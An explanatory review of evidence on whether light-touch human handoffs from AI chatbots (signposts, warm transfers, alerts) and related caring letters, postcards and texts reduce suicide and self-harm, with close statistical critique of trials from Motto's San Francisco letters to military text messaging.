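# Does a Light-Touch Human Handoff from an AI System Reduce Harm?

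## What a light-touch handoff is and how its effect is expressed

In a handoff, an AI system brings a person into contact with a user it judges to be at risk. A chatbot may show a helpline number to someone who has written about wanting to die, connect them to a counsellor, or alert a relative. A handoff is light-touch if it is brief, cheap and undemanding, which in practice means it takes minutes of human time per user and involves no course of treatment. Most research on whether such contact reduces harm concerns suicide and self-harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates that in any given week 0.15% of the chatbot's users have a conversation with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) calculates that this is more than 1.35 million people, if the company's figure of 900 million users is right.

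Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, was a user of this kind. In the autumn of 2024 she set up ChatGPT as a therapist named Harry, using a prompt that other people had shared on Reddit. According to an account archived in the AI Incident Database, she wrote to it in early November that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving, but did not want to because of what it would do to her family. The chatbot urged her to reach out to someone "right now, if you can", and asked how it could keep supporting her. She told it that she had kept these thoughts from everyone, including her human therapist, and meant to continue doing so. ChatGPT also gave her the number for 988, the American suicide and crisis line. NPR reports that it is unclear whether she ever called. She died by suicide in early February 2025, and her parents learned of the conversations months later. Her prompt complicates the case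 because, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple*, it had told the chatbot not to refer her to professionals or outside resources and to keep everything private.

A system that receives such a message must respond somehow, even if only by continuing the conversation. The possible responses differ mainly in how intrusive they are.

### Handoffs from least to most intrusive

The mildest handoff is a signpost, a message that names a helpline or service and leaves the user to make contact. Rottenberg received one, and so does almost anyone who now discloses suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations, and every conversation produced a recommendation to seek outside help.

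In a warm transfer, the system connects the user directly to a person who already knows the reason for the transfer. *Voices from the Field* (Scaffidi, Reuland and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice for calls transferred between 988, the US crisis line, and 911, the US emergency number. The call taker tells the caller about the transfer, asks for consent where possible, and stays on the line to explain the situation so that the caller need not repeat it. The call taker shares only pertinent information and leaves once the other party has answered. A transfer does not qualify if the call taker just announces it and treats the caller's staying on the line as consent. *Warm Handoff Plus*, guidance from the US health agency AHRQ, describes an in-person medical version in which one staff member briefs the next in front of the patient, who can correct the account immediately.

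At the start of 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no chatbot company that escalated self-harm cases to direct human support instead of just naming an outside service. Their paper, *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), was a primer for a workshop of the non-profit Partnership on AI. The workshop's participants called the warm handoff a core design problem that remains largely unsolved.

A human can also contact the user first, by writing or calling. Caring letters, which express concern and ask for nothing in return, are one example. This approach may suit people who would never call a helpline, because the user does not have to do anything. The drawback is that a stranger then knows about the danger and has the user's address or phone number.

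An alert goes to a third person, usually a relative or friend. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that, once trained staff have reviewed the conversation, notifies someone the user chose in advance. The recipient may end up doing a lot. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024): Supplemental Guide* (2024) suggests measures for worried third parties such as removing access to lethal means, keeping close watch until an appointment, and taking the person at risk to a clinician or an emergency room.

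Emergency dispatch sends police, firefighters or an ambulance crew. It is voluntary if the person asks for it or freely agrees, and involuntary otherwise. The *988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy 2024* allows counsellors to start an involuntary intervention only as a last resort. Either an attempt must already be under way, or a person at imminent risk must still be unwilling or unable to act for their own safety after the counsellor has tried to de-escalate and to agree on something less invasive. Imminent risk means the counsellor believes that, if nobody acts, the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future. Dispatch also affects milder options such as helplines. Saltz and Leibowicz write that some people avoid helplines altogether because they fear a call could end in an involuntary psychiatric hold.

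Signposts, warm transfers, single messages or calls, and alerts all count as light-touch. Emergency dispatch does not, because it requires a crew and may lead to a hospital stay. A handoff that takes more staff time is not necessarily more intrusive. A warm transfer takes more staff time than an alert but discloses less, because the family is never told. An alert that takes a reviewer a few minutes may also lead a parent to spend several weeks watching their child. A handoff's effect includes all its consequences, good and bad.

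### The causal question

The effect of a handoff is the difference between what happens to the people a system flags as being at risk when the handoff takes place and what would have happened to the same people, over the same period, without it. In statistical notation, each person has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the handoff and Y(0) without it, and the effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) across everyone flagged. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person, and most of the difficulty in this field lies in finding a good substitute for the missing outcome.

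For a warm transfer, "without it" realistically means with a signpost, since chatbots already give those. Many users also have other help. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 people who had recently had mental health problems and had gone to AI for emotional support, and found that most were already in clinical care. Rottenberg had a therapist and lived with her parents. The effect of a handoff is only what it adds, if anything, to the help people already have.

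Her mother, Laura Reiley, told NPR that without the chatbot her daughter would probably have opened up to the people around her, and might be alive. Reiley's claim is about what would have happened with no chatbot at all. The effect of a handoff is what would have happened if the chatbot had only responded differently to the message about Thanksgiving. Whether Reiley is right doesn't settle whether a better handoff would have helped.

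Operators can easily report that a user was referred, but this only describes what the system did. For the referral to make the user safer, the user has to read the message, make contact and get an answer, and the conversation has to change what the user does next. Nepal and colleagues note that only a minority of people who see crisis line information while searching online about suicide go on to call, and programmes to promote help-seeking have improved attitudes to it without, on average, changing behaviour. A referral can also do some harm. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had turned to conversational AI in a crisis, some respondents said that being sent to a helpline left them more frustrated and feeling dismissed.

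A report that the user was fine afterwards describes the user's outcome, but it does not show that the handoff caused it. Most people at high risk survive whatever anyone does. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die over the next couple of years. At that rate, 96 or 97 would survive even if the handoff did nothing. Risk also rises and falls, sometimes within one conversation, and a system tends to flag people near a peak, so many will feel better the next day simply because the peak has passed. Similarly, a death after a handoff does not prove that the contact was useless for everyone else.

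Comparing users who accepted a handoff with users who declined it is not enough to show whether the handoff helped, because the two groups differ in other ways. Nepal and colleagues describe help negation, in which people become less willing to seek help as their symptoms worsen. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the preference for crisis escalation fell as clinical severity rose. If the users who accept a handoff were in less danger to begin with, they will do better even if the handoff has no effect.

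Randomisation deals with this by letting chance decide which flagged users get the handoff. The two groups will then be alike on average in severity, willingness, family support and everything else, measured or not. The group without the handoff therefore shows what would have happened to the other group without it.

### Four ways to express the result

Suppose a company randomised 20,000 flagged users. Half got the usual signpost and half were offered a warm transfer, which 40% of them accepted. The numbers in this example are invented.

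| Group | People | Attempted suicide within a year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the transfer and reached a human | 4,000 | 120 | 3% |
| Offered the transfer but reached nobody | 6,000 | 780 | 13% |
| Everyone offered the transfer | 10,000 | 900 | 9% |
| Everyone given the usual signpost | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The absolute risk difference is one share minus the other, here 9% − 10%, or one percentage point fewer people attempting suicide. It is the easiest figure to interpret because it converts directly to a number of people, in this case 100 fewer per 10,000.

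The odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other. Among those offered the transfer, 900 people attempted suicide and 9,100 did not, so the odds are 900/9,100, or 0.099. In the signpost group they are 1,000/9,000, or 0.111. The odds ratio is therefore 0.89, and a value below 1 means fewer events with the intervention. Researchers often pool trials with odds ratios, but an odds ratio doesn't show how common the outcome was. A ratio of 0.89 means that about one person in 100 avoids a suicide attempt if 10% would otherwise make one, but only about one in 920 if 1% would. For common outcomes, the odds ratio also suggests a larger effect than the change in risk does. If a handoff cut the share of people with suicidal thoughts from 50% to 40%, the risk would fall by a fifth, but the odds ratio would be 0.67, a one-third drop in the odds.

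The number needed to treat is how many people must get the offer for one fewer to suffer the outcome. It is 1 divided by the absolute risk difference, so here it is 1/0.01, or 100. Forty of those 100 people would talk to a counsellor. At fifteen minutes each, that is ten hours of counsellor time for each person spared a suicide attempt, so even an effect this small could be worthwhile. The number is hard to interpret without its outcome and period, which here are a suicide attempt and one year.

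An intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone in the groups to which they were randomised, whether or not they received the help. Here the risk was 9% in the group offered a transfer and 10% in the signpost group. In the top two rows of the table, people who reached a human had a 3% risk and people who did not had a 13% risk. Most of that gap existed before anyone spoke to a counsellor, so comparing these two groups would wrongly suggest that talking to a counsellor cuts suicide attempts by more than three-quarters. If the offer alone changed nothing for the 6,000 who reached nobody, the signpost group should contain about 6,000 similar people with about 780 attempts. That leaves 220 attempts among the 4,000 who would have accepted a transfer, or 5.5%. On this assumption, the transfer lowered their risk by 2.5 points, from 5.5% to 3%, which is a quarter of the 10-point gap in the naive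 comparison. The assumption could fail, for instance if the offer itself annoyed people, but the intention-to-treat figure does not depend on it.

### Ideation, attempts, hospital visits and deaths

"Harm" in this literature can mean suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide), self-harm, hospital visits or death. Self-harm is any deliberate self-injury or self-poisoning, and a suicide attempt is self-harm with some intent to die. Trials differ in which of these outcomes they count, and a handoff can change one without changing the others.

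Suicidal ideation ranges from a passive wish to be dead to a definite intention. Researchers measure it by asking people, so they have no answers from anyone who has stopped replying. A kind message could make these thoughts less frequent without changing the number of attempts. Conversely, a relative who removes the means of suicide from the house may prevent a death even if the person's suicidal thoughts don't ease.

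Hospital visits are easy to count from records but hard to interpret. A handoff that works may lead someone who would otherwise have stayed at home in danger to go to an emergency department, so visits can rise while harm falls. Records also miss people who injure themselves and tell nobody. The result can also depend on whether a trial counts people or episodes. If a few patients who used to come in ten times a year now come in five times, episodes fall sharply while the share of people who harm themselves stays the same.

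Deaths matter most and are the hardest to study. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that men die by suicide at significantly higher rates than women, while women attempt it at significantly higher rates. A handoff that appealed mainly to women could therefore reduce attempts a good deal and deaths only a little. Deaths are also rare. If one flagged user in 200 died within a year, there would be about 50 deaths in the invented trial's signpost group, and 45 in the handoff group if the handoff prevented a tenth of them. Chance alone often produces a difference of five deaths, even in a trial of 20,000 people.

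Most of the evidence on these outcomes predates chatbots, because that is when researchers ran randomised trials of this kind of brief human contact. Varadarajan and colleagues observe that trials of therapeutic chatbots tend to exclude people with acute or high-risk conditions. These are the people a handoff is meant for.

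## Randomised trials of letters and postcards

The oldest of these trials began in San Francisco in 1969. The psychiatrist Jerome Motto wanted to reach people who leave a psychiatric hospital and then refuse further treatment or soon drop out of it. He thought they would feel less isolated if someone stayed in touch for years, as long as that person wrote first and demanded nothing. Researchers now call such messages caring contacts, and most later postcard trials borrow from his design.

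### Motto's letters in San Francisco

By 1974 Motto's staff had identified 3,005 people admitted to nine psychiatric units because they were depressed or suicidal. The staff interviewed each of them for two to four hours. Thirty days after discharge, the staff found that 1,939 had started therapy and continued it, while 843 had declined it or dropped out. Motto randomly assigned 389 of these 843 people to receive letters and 454 to receive no further contact.

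The staff member who had interviewed the patient sent the letters. Each was individually typed and worded differently, and answered anything the patient had written back. A typical letter mentioned that some time had passed since the hospital stay, added "we hope things are going well for you", and said that the staff would be glad of a note. It came with a self-addressed, unstamped envelope. Patients were sent 24 letters over five years: monthly for four months, every two months for the next eight, and every three months for the last four years. Eleven people asked for the letters to stop. About a quarter of the group wrote back appreciatively. One of them wrote, "You are the most persistent son of a bitch I've ever encountered", and concluded that the interest must be sincere.

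Motto then searched death certificates, coroners' records and state health records, and asked families. The table gives the running total of suicides.

| Years since discharge | Letters (389 people) | No contact (454 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 (1.0%) | 10 (2.2%) |
| 2 | 7 (1.8%) | 16 (3.5%) |
| 3 | 9 (2.3%) | 19 (4.2%) |
| 5 | 15 (3.9%) | 21 (4.6%) |
| 10 | 19 (4.9%) | 25 (5.5%) |
| 15 | 25 (6.4%) | 26 (5.7%) |

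After two years, the suicide rate was about twice as high without letters as with them. The absolute difference was 1.7 percentage points, so the number needed to treat was about 58. This would be a large effect for such a cheap intervention.

Motto's two-year result is based on 23 suicides, 7 of them among people who got letters. If that group had died at the same rate as the others, about 14 of them would have died. Motto reported a p-value of 0.043, the probability of a gap at least this large if the letters did nothing. But he used a one-tailed test, which counts only gaps that favour the letters. The usual two-tailed test would roughly double the figure to 0.09, above the conventional limit of 0.05. A rough 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) runs from a suicide rate 3.9 percentage points lower with letters to one 0.4 points higher. When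 Motto applied his test to all five years of letters, the difference was not significant.

The uneven group sizes raise another doubt. If each of the 843 people had an equal chance of being assigned to either group, a split as uneven as 389 and 454 would occur only about one time in 40, and Motto did not explain it. He recorded that everyone in the letters group had received at least two letters. If he excluded people who died or disappeared before receiving a second letter, his count would have missed some early suicides and made the group look safer than it was. We cannot tell from his account whether he did this.

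The letters group's advantage did not last. From the third year on, 18 people in that group died by suicide, compared with 10 in the other, and in year 14 the cumulative percentages crossed. Motto's interpretation was that contact protects people while it is frequent, and that the protection fades as the letters become less frequent and stop. The timing fits, since the gap opened in the first year, when the letters came most often, and had begun to close by the fifth. But a chance gap would also tend to shrink as more deaths accumulated, and the numbers are too small to tell the two explanations apart. If the letters did postpone deaths by several years, that would still be a large benefit.

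Motto's records also show why he needed to randomise. The five-year suicide rate was 6.2% among people who accepted ongoing treatment and 4.6% among people who refused it and got no letters. Treatment probably didn't cause the difference. Motto thought the people who accepted it might have been more severely and chronically ill. With chatbot users, the concern was that people who accept a handoff might be in less danger than people who decline. Here the bias seems to have run the other way, so researchers can't correct for such a bias by guessing its direction.

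The remaining 223 patients were not in the trial because they had died within 30 days, staff could not find them, or they had not answered three inquiries. Of these, 35 (15.7%) died by suicide within five years, so the people in greatest danger were those a letter was least likely to reach.

### Newcastle: fewer overdoses, but hardly fewer people taking them

Motto encouraged a group in Newcastle, Australia, to adapt his letters for people treated at a hospital for deliberate self-poisoning. *Postcards from the EDge project* (Carter, Clover and colleagues, 2005) randomised 772 of them. All got the usual treatment, and 378 were also assigned to receive eight postcards in sealed envelopes over the following year, for less than 15 Australian dollars per person. The researchers asked only the people assigned to postcards for consent to receive them. Seventy-six refused, but the intention-to-treat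 analysis kept them in the postcard group. Because the hospital's toxicology service recorded almost every poisoning in the region, the researchers could count repeats without relying on questionnaires.

The researchers had chosen two outcomes, the share of people who poisoned themselves again and the number of times they did so. The two outcomes gave conflicting results.

| In the 12 months after discharge | Postcards (378 people) | No postcards (394 people) |
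|---|---|---|
| People with at least one repeat | 57 (15.1%) | 68 (17.3%) |
| Repeat episodes | 101 | 192 |
| Women with three or more repeats | 6 | 18 |
| Episodes among those women | 31 | 125 |
| Episodes among everyone else | 70 | 67 |

The share of people who repeated was two percentage points lower with postcards (confidence interval from seven points lower to three points higher), which is compatible with a useful effect or with none. However, Carter and colleagues report an incidence risk ratio of 0.55 (interval 0.35 to 0.87), meaning that the postcard group had 55% as many episodes per person as the other group.

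Both results can be true because a few people account for many of the episodes. Twenty-four women out of 772 participants had three or more repeats, and they made more than half of all the repeat visits. They also account for the whole difference between the groups. Among everyone else, the postcard group had 70 episodes and the other group had 67. This pattern is common in self-harm. According to *The Incidence and Repetition of Hospital-Treated Deliberate Self Harm*, an analysis of Ireland's national registry, 453 of 48,206 people (1%) came to hospital at least ten times in seven years and made 11% of the visits.

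The postcards may have stopped a dozen women from becoming heavy repeaters, which would be a real and important effect, so it would be wrong to exclude the 24 women and conclude that the postcards did nothing. But chance may instead have put more women who were going to repeat many times into the group without postcards. Carter and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for a few people having many episodes, and this widened the interval accordingly. With only 6 of these women in one group and 18 in the other, though, no model can establish which explanation is right.

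At baseline, 17% of people in each group had an earlier admission for self-poisoning, so the randomisation balanced the share of previous repeaters. The paper gives only the median number of earlier admissions, which was zero in both groups, so readers can't tell how many very frequent repeaters each group contained. Women made up 74% of the group without postcards and 62% of the group with them. Among women alone, which removes that imbalance, the ratio was still 0.54, while among men it was 0.97. But the researchers had not planned to analyse the sexes separately, and they advise caution about the result.

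The difference lasted, with 145 repeat episodes in the postcard group and 310 in the control group by two years. Carter, Clover and colleagues, in *Postcards from the EDge* (2013), found 252 episodes with postcards and 484 without by five years, while the shares of people who had repeated were 24.9% and 27.2%. Women with three or more repeats again accounted for nearly all of the gap. The last three years, long after the final postcard, therefore had 107 episodes with postcards and 174 without. Carter and colleagues suggest that some people may have learned to do something else in a crisis. But the difference would also have lasted if the groups had differed from the beginning, because people who repeat frequently tend to continue. In San Francisco, the advantage faded before the letters stopped.

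Over five years, five people in the postcard group and six in the other group died by suicide, and 22 in each group died of any cause, so deaths do not settle the question. The fall in episodes saved 306 bed days, so it would be worthwhile for a hospital even if it came from only a few patients. The share of patients who repeated is a better measure of how many people a postcard keeps from harming themselves, and the evidence that postcards reduce that share is much weaker.

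### Tehran and Christchurch

A team in Tehran adapted the Australian postcards and ran the largest postcard trial, recruiting 2,300 people at the city's main poisoning hospital in 2006. Half of them got eight illustrated cards over a year, plus one on their birthday. The cards' wording varied and included good wishes, advice and encouragement, and several cards offered contact with the doctors who had treated the patient. Care after a hospital stay in Tehran was poor, and nearly three-quarters of the people the team later interviewed had had no outpatient follow-up, whereas the Newcastle hospital assessed every patient and referred them to aftercare.

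The results were better than in Newcastle. After a year, 3.0% of the people who got cards reported a suicide attempt, compared with 5.1% of the others, or one fewer person reporting an attempt for every 46 sent cards. Suicidal thoughts were also less common among people who got cards (29.0% compared with 41.7%). Only seven people reported more than one attempt, so a few people with many attempts could not explain the difference in attempts.

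The trial relied mostly on what people told a research psychologist, usually by telephone, and the psychologist knew who had received cards. Someone who has had a year of kind messages from a hospital may be reluctant to tell it about an attempt. The team argues that a wish to please would also have reduced reports of self-cutting, which barely differed between the groups, at 4.0% and 4.7%. That is a fair argument, but people may feel differently about admitting the two things. Only 16 people, nine with cards and seven without, reported attempts that had brought them back to the hospital, where the team could check its records. Official records showed seven deaths in the card group and two in the other. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither favours the cards. The team also lost touch with 187 people. The result for suicidal thoughts would hold under almost any assumption about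 them, but a modest difference in attempts among them would be enough to eliminate the result for attempts.

*Postcard intervention for repeat self-harm* (Beautrais, Gibb and colleagues, 2010) tested a shorter series of six cards, sent over a year to people who had come to the psychiatric emergency service in Christchurch, New Zealand, after self-harm of any kind. The researchers planned to recruit 700 people but stopped after eight months with 327, because clinical staff were reluctant to sign patients up and an interim analysis showed far fewer repeat visits to the service among people who got cards. Stopping a trial early because of a large difference between groups tends to exaggerate the effect, since these differences vary widely while a trial is small.

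The card group made fewer repeat visits than the other group, but it had also made fewer visits in the year before the trial. The final figures, which count visits to either the psychiatric service or the emergency department, were 57 repeat visits per 100 people in the card group and 78 in the other group. That ratio of 0.73 resembles the Newcastle result. In the year before the trial, however, the card group had made 31 visits per 100 people and the other group 61. In a single trial of 327 people, chance can easily give one group more of the heavy repeaters, and it apparently did here.

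Between the two years, visits rose by 26 per 100 people in the card group and by 17 per 100 in the other. The card group finished with fewer visits because it had started with fewer. Beautrais and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier visits in their regression, which in effect compares people with the same history. This raised the ratio for all repeat visits from 0.73 to 1.07, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.43. The share of people who came back at all was also nearly identical after adjustment, at 26.6% and 27.2%. Some advantage remained in visits to the psychiatric service alone, with a ratio of 0.65, but it did not meet the stricter threshold the team had set when it decided to stop early.

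Carter and colleagues regard the Christchurch result as equivocal because stopping early left the trial too small and the investigators chose the adjustment after seeing the data. Both points are right, and the confidence interval includes a fall of a fifth in visits. The adjustment is still reasonable, since earlier self-harm is one of the best predictors of repeat self-harm and the imbalance between the groups was about twofold. The intervals may even be too narrow, because Beautrais and colleagues used a model that treats ten visits by one person much like single visits by ten people. The Newcastle group had rejected that model because its data were so uneven. The Christchurch trial makes the Newcastle result less convincing by showing that a chance surplus of heavy repeaters in one group can produce the same pattern, but it does not prove that postcards fail.

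### A single personalised card in Kaohsiung

*Employing crisis postcards with case management in Kaohsiung, Taiwan* (Chen, Ho and colleagues, 2013) tested a card that was closer to a portable safety plan than to a letter from someone who asks for nothing. All 761 participants had recently attempted suicide and were offered three months of case management, with at least six contacts from a nurse, psychologist or social worker. At the end, half received one wallet-sized card listing the coping strategies they had worked out with their case manager and places to turn to in a crisis.

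Over six months, people assigned to the card made another attempt at a 16% lower rate than people assigned to no card (hazard ratio 0.84, interval 0.56 to 1.29). The interval is wide enough that the result is compatible with either a substantial benefit or a modest harm. The trial assigned people by the last digit of their identity number, odd for the card and even for no card. The digit is as good as random, but staff who saw it could work out someone's group before enrolling them.

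Chen and colleagues also report a ratio of 0.39, which suggests a much larger effect. It compares only the 250 people who completed case management and read the card with people in the other group who completed case management. This has the same flaw as comparing users who reach a counsellor with users who don't. Half of the people who got the card but never read it had attempted suicide before, compared with about a third of the readers. Removing them from one group while leaving their counterparts in the other makes the card look effective whether or not it works. The researchers acknowledge this and treat the intention-to-treat result as their main finding.

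### Caring letters from the Veterans Crisis Line

The postcard trials all followed up people whom a hospital or suicide prevention centre had already seen in person. An AI system that passes a user to a helpline would more often be dealing with someone whom no such service has seen. The closest evidence comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), whose crisis line began sending caring letters to callers in June 2020. Reger, Legler and colleagues (2024) evaluated the programme in *Caring Letters Sent by a Clinician or Peer to At-Risk Veterans*, which they believe is the largest study of such letters so far.

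The researchers assigned letters to all 102,709 veterans in the trial and randomised only who signed them, either a clinician with the title "Dr." or a fellow veteran. Each veteran was to get nine cards in a year, eight on much the same schedule as in Newcastle and one on Veterans Day. The envelopes also held a card listing the crisis line's number and other sources of help. Among the 94,310 people in the main analysis, 7.4% of those with a fellow veteran's letters attempted suicide within a year, compared with 7.6% of those with a clinician's. This lack of a detectable difference is consistent with both kinds of letter working equally well or with neither working.

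To test whether the letters had any effect, Reger and colleagues had to compare recipients with veterans who had not been sent letters, mostly because they had called before the programme existed or had not given enough information to be identified. The comparison was not randomised, and covered 87,926 veterans who were sent letters and 139,576 calls from veterans who were not. Some people appear in both groups because they had also called earlier. Within a year, 7.7% of the group sent letters and 7.8% of the comparison group attempted suicide. The adjusted hazard ratio was 1.02, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.09.

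The two groups had called at different times, and the Covid-19 pandemic began in between. The researchers had planned to deal with this through a difference-in-differences analysis, which takes the change over time in the group that gets the letters and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that does not. This cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a lockdown. The method assumes that outcomes in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the letters, but the earlier data did not support that assumption. If the groups were already drifting apart, a gap between them after the letters began could be a continuation of that drift.

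Reger and colleagues relied instead on a survival analysis that adjusted for age, sex, illnesses, earlier attempts, earlier care, the month and year of the call, and whether the call came after the pandemic began. This adjustment can make the groups comparable only on what was recorded. People who called a crisis line in the second half of 2020, for example, may have differed from those who called in 2019 in the kind of trouble they were in, which nobody recorded.

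After adjustment, veterans who got letters made their first outpatient mental health visit in the following year at a rate 19% higher than comparable veterans who did not (hazard ratio 1.19). In the raw figures, the letters group was less likely to have such a visit (70.9%, against 75.1% of the comparison group). Adjustment can reverse the result because the groups already differed in the year before the call, when 58.5% of the letters group and 64.9% of the comparison group had made such a visit. People who have recently been in care are more likely to be in care the next year, so the letters group would be expected to use less of it. From one year to the next, the share with a visit rose by 12.5 points in the letters group and 10.2 points in the comparison group.

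The adjusted figure is probably a better guide than the raw one. But it is reliable only if the model accounts for every other difference between the groups, including the pandemic's effect on clinic use. The failed check on parallel trends is a reason to doubt that it does. After adjustment, emergency visits also rose by 11% and psychiatric admissions by 14%. These increases could mean that people sought help sooner, or that more of them were in crisis.

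Motto's San Francisco trial randomised people to letters or nothing, but it recorded only 23 deaths in two years. For suicide attempts, Reger and colleagues had more than 17,000 people with attempts, so chance hardly matters, but the groups may not have been comparable. One bias probably worked against the letters. Veterans who use more VA care give its staff more opportunities to record an attempt, and Reger and colleagues note that this would make a benefit harder to see. This bias could hide a small effect, but it would have to be very strong to hide one as large as Motto reported. The most reasonable conclusion is that these letters, sent to these callers, did not prevent a large share of attempts.

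Letters might still help other people more. The comparison included only veterans who had used VA health care in the previous two years, and most of them already had some mental health care, whereas Motto's patients had turned it down. If letters help because they are the only sign of interest a person gets, veterans already in care are a poor group to test them on. The trials only partly fit this idea. The cards seemed to help in Tehran, where aftercare was scarce, but not in Christchurch, where the usual treatment included referral to mental health services. In Newcastle, however, care was unusually thorough and repeat episodes still fell by almost half.

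### Did the letters make people feel connected?

Motto's explanation was connectedness, a feeling of being joined to something meaningful outside oneself. A letter sent with nothing expected in return would show the recipient that somebody remembered them and thought well of them. He expected little from one letter but thought the effect would build up over many. The replies he received make this plausible. One patient wrote that someone cared what happened to them even though their family had thrown them out.

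He did not test this explanation. He counted deaths but did not measure how isolated anyone felt, so a lower suicide rate would have supported any account of why letters work. His own project suggests that, for some patients, the letters may have mattered mainly as a way back into treatment. These patients had refused care and, when a new crisis came, were too embarrassed to go back or did not know how, and they or their families asked the letter writer for help.

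Later researchers discussed both explanations. Carter and colleagues thought connectedness was a reasonable guess but had not assessed it. When an editorial suggested that such contacts work by getting people to use mental health services more, Carter's team replied that their postcard group had fewer psychiatric admissions over five years, 447 against 710. As with the overdoses, that gap came mainly from women with three or more admissions, and the share of people admitted at least once was slightly higher with postcards. Carter's team had no data on outpatient care. The Tehran team asked about it and found that almost the same proportion of each group had received none, 72% and 73%. Among the veterans, care apparently rose while attempts did not fall. These findings don't support the idea that messages prevent self-harm by getting people to use services, but they don't rule it out for the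 few who wrote back to Motto's staff.

If each message adds to the effect, people who receive more of them should do better. In Tehran, the number of cards people remembered receiving was unrelated to whether they reported suicidal thoughts or attempts. People who didn't believe the cards could help prevent suicide had about 49 times the odds of an attempt of those who did. However, only 37 people lacked this belief, and some may have doubted the cards because they had attempted suicide despite receiving them.

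The only randomised comparison that bears on the nature of the bond is between letters with different signatures. Letters signed by a peer did no more than the others, although they might have been expected to if veterans feel closer to other veterans. But neither signatory had met the recipient. In interviews, many recipients could not remember who had sent the cards but described in detail how the cards had made them feel. Reger and colleagues suspect that letters from a stranger are weaker than letters from someone the person knows. In the San Francisco trial, the writer had spent hours with the patient, but the two trials also differed in period, patients and the outcome counted, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of knowing the sender.

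None of these trials measured whether letters made people feel more connected and whether the people who felt more connected were then less likely to harm themselves. A trial could do this by asking all participants about loneliness after a few months, then counting later attempts. It could also send another group impersonal mail just as often, such as a list of clinic opening hours. If that group did as well as the people who received expressions of concern, the concern would not explain the benefit.

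## Randomised trials of texts, emails, phone calls and crisis cards

Texts and phone calls are a closer model than letters for what an AI system might trigger, because they can reach someone within minutes of a worrying message rather than days. The trials range from automated texts that recipients can't answer to an hour with a clinician followed by months of calls, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the human exchange matters.

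### Automated texts in Sydney

*Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* (Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest thing to a trial of impersonal messages. People treated for self-harm at three hospitals in Sydney received nine automated texts over a year. The texts greeted each person by name, expressed concern and encouraged them to ring a crisis team or helpline if they needed to. Recipients knew that the messages were automated and that they could not reply.

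Over two years, the 373 people in the text group made 22% fewer repeat visits per person than the 431 who got only the usual treatment (incidence rate ratio 0.78, interval 0.66 to 0.91). But almost the same share of each group came back at least once, 24.1% with texts and 25.3% without, and the first repeat visit came no later in the text group. The postcard trial in Newcastle had a similar result, and in both trials the difference seemed to come from women who returned often. The researchers reported 123 fewer repeat visits in the text group, but part of that difference arises only because the group was smaller. In groups of equal size, a ratio of 0.78 would mean roughly 80 fewer.

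Stevens and colleagues asked for consent only from people assigned to texts, and excluded those who refused. The Newcastle team kept people who refused in its analysis, which is safer, because once they are excluded, chance alone no longer determines who is in each group. The 88 people excluded in Sydney, some of whom were ineligible, were if anything slightly less likely to harm themselves again, so excluding them probably did not make the texts look more effective. The number of very frequent repeaters among them matters more, but the researchers do not report it.

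The interval is probably also too narrow, because the Sydney team used the same kind of model as the Christchurch team. They checked whether their data were too uneven for the model, and the data narrowly passed. But going by the published percentages, only about 200 people made all of the several hundred repeat visits, so a few individuals could have had a large influence on the result.

The schedule may also have missed the most dangerous weeks. The first text went out a month after discharge, and Stevens and colleagues note that about a third of repeat attempts happen within the first 30 days. Four people in the comparison group died by suicide and nobody in the text group did, but four deaths are too few to show whether the texts made a difference.

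### Texts that soldiers could answer

The clinical psychologist Kate Comtois led a trial in which a person replied if the recipient wrote back. Her team recruited soldiers and Marines with suicidal thoughts at three US military installations between 2013 and 2016 and analysed 657 of them. More than four-fifths were men, and 44% had attempted suicide before. Everyone got standard military care, and half also received 11 texts over a year, the first on day one and the second a week later. MSRC's *Military Continuity Project (MCP)*, a summary from the consortium that supports such research, gives an example: "Hey Joe- hope things are going well and you're having a good week." Clinicians answered replies according to a protocol, which the team later loosened to let the clinicians respond naturally.

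The team had chosen two primary outcomes in advance: suicidal thoughts at the end of the year, and a hospital stay or medical evacuation because of suicide risk. The texts made no significant difference to either, and they did not change visits to emergency departments. The favourable results came from secondary outcomes.

| Over the year | Texts | Standard care only | Odds ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
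| Any suicidal thoughts | 172 of 216 (79.6%) | 179 of 204 (87.7%) | 0.56 (0.33 to 0.95) |
| A suicide attempt | 21 of 233 (9.0%) | 34 of 228 (14.9%) | 0.52 (0.29 to 0.92) |

The odds of having any suicidal thoughts were 44% lower among people who got texts, but such thoughts were so common that the share of people who had them was only about a tenth lower. The odds of attempting suicide were 48% lower, and the risk was about 40% lower. Taken at face value, this means one fewer person attempted suicide for every 17 who got texts.

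There are good reasons to be cautious about this finding. Both results had a p-value of 0.03, and the team tested several other outcomes that showed no effect. Testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one or two will favour the intervention by chance. Almost a third of the participants also missed the one-year assessment. If 12% of those missing from each group had attempted suicide, the overall rates would be about 10% with texts and 14% without, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

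The count of attempts came from interviews. According to MSRC, participants described attempts for which they had not sought medical care, which hospital records would have missed. This could explain why attempts fell while hospital stays did not. Relying on interviews also raises the same doubt as in Tehran, that people may be more reluctant to admit an attempt to a team that has been kind to them for a year. A team member said the results were "not blowing the roof off anything", though she considered them clinically significant.

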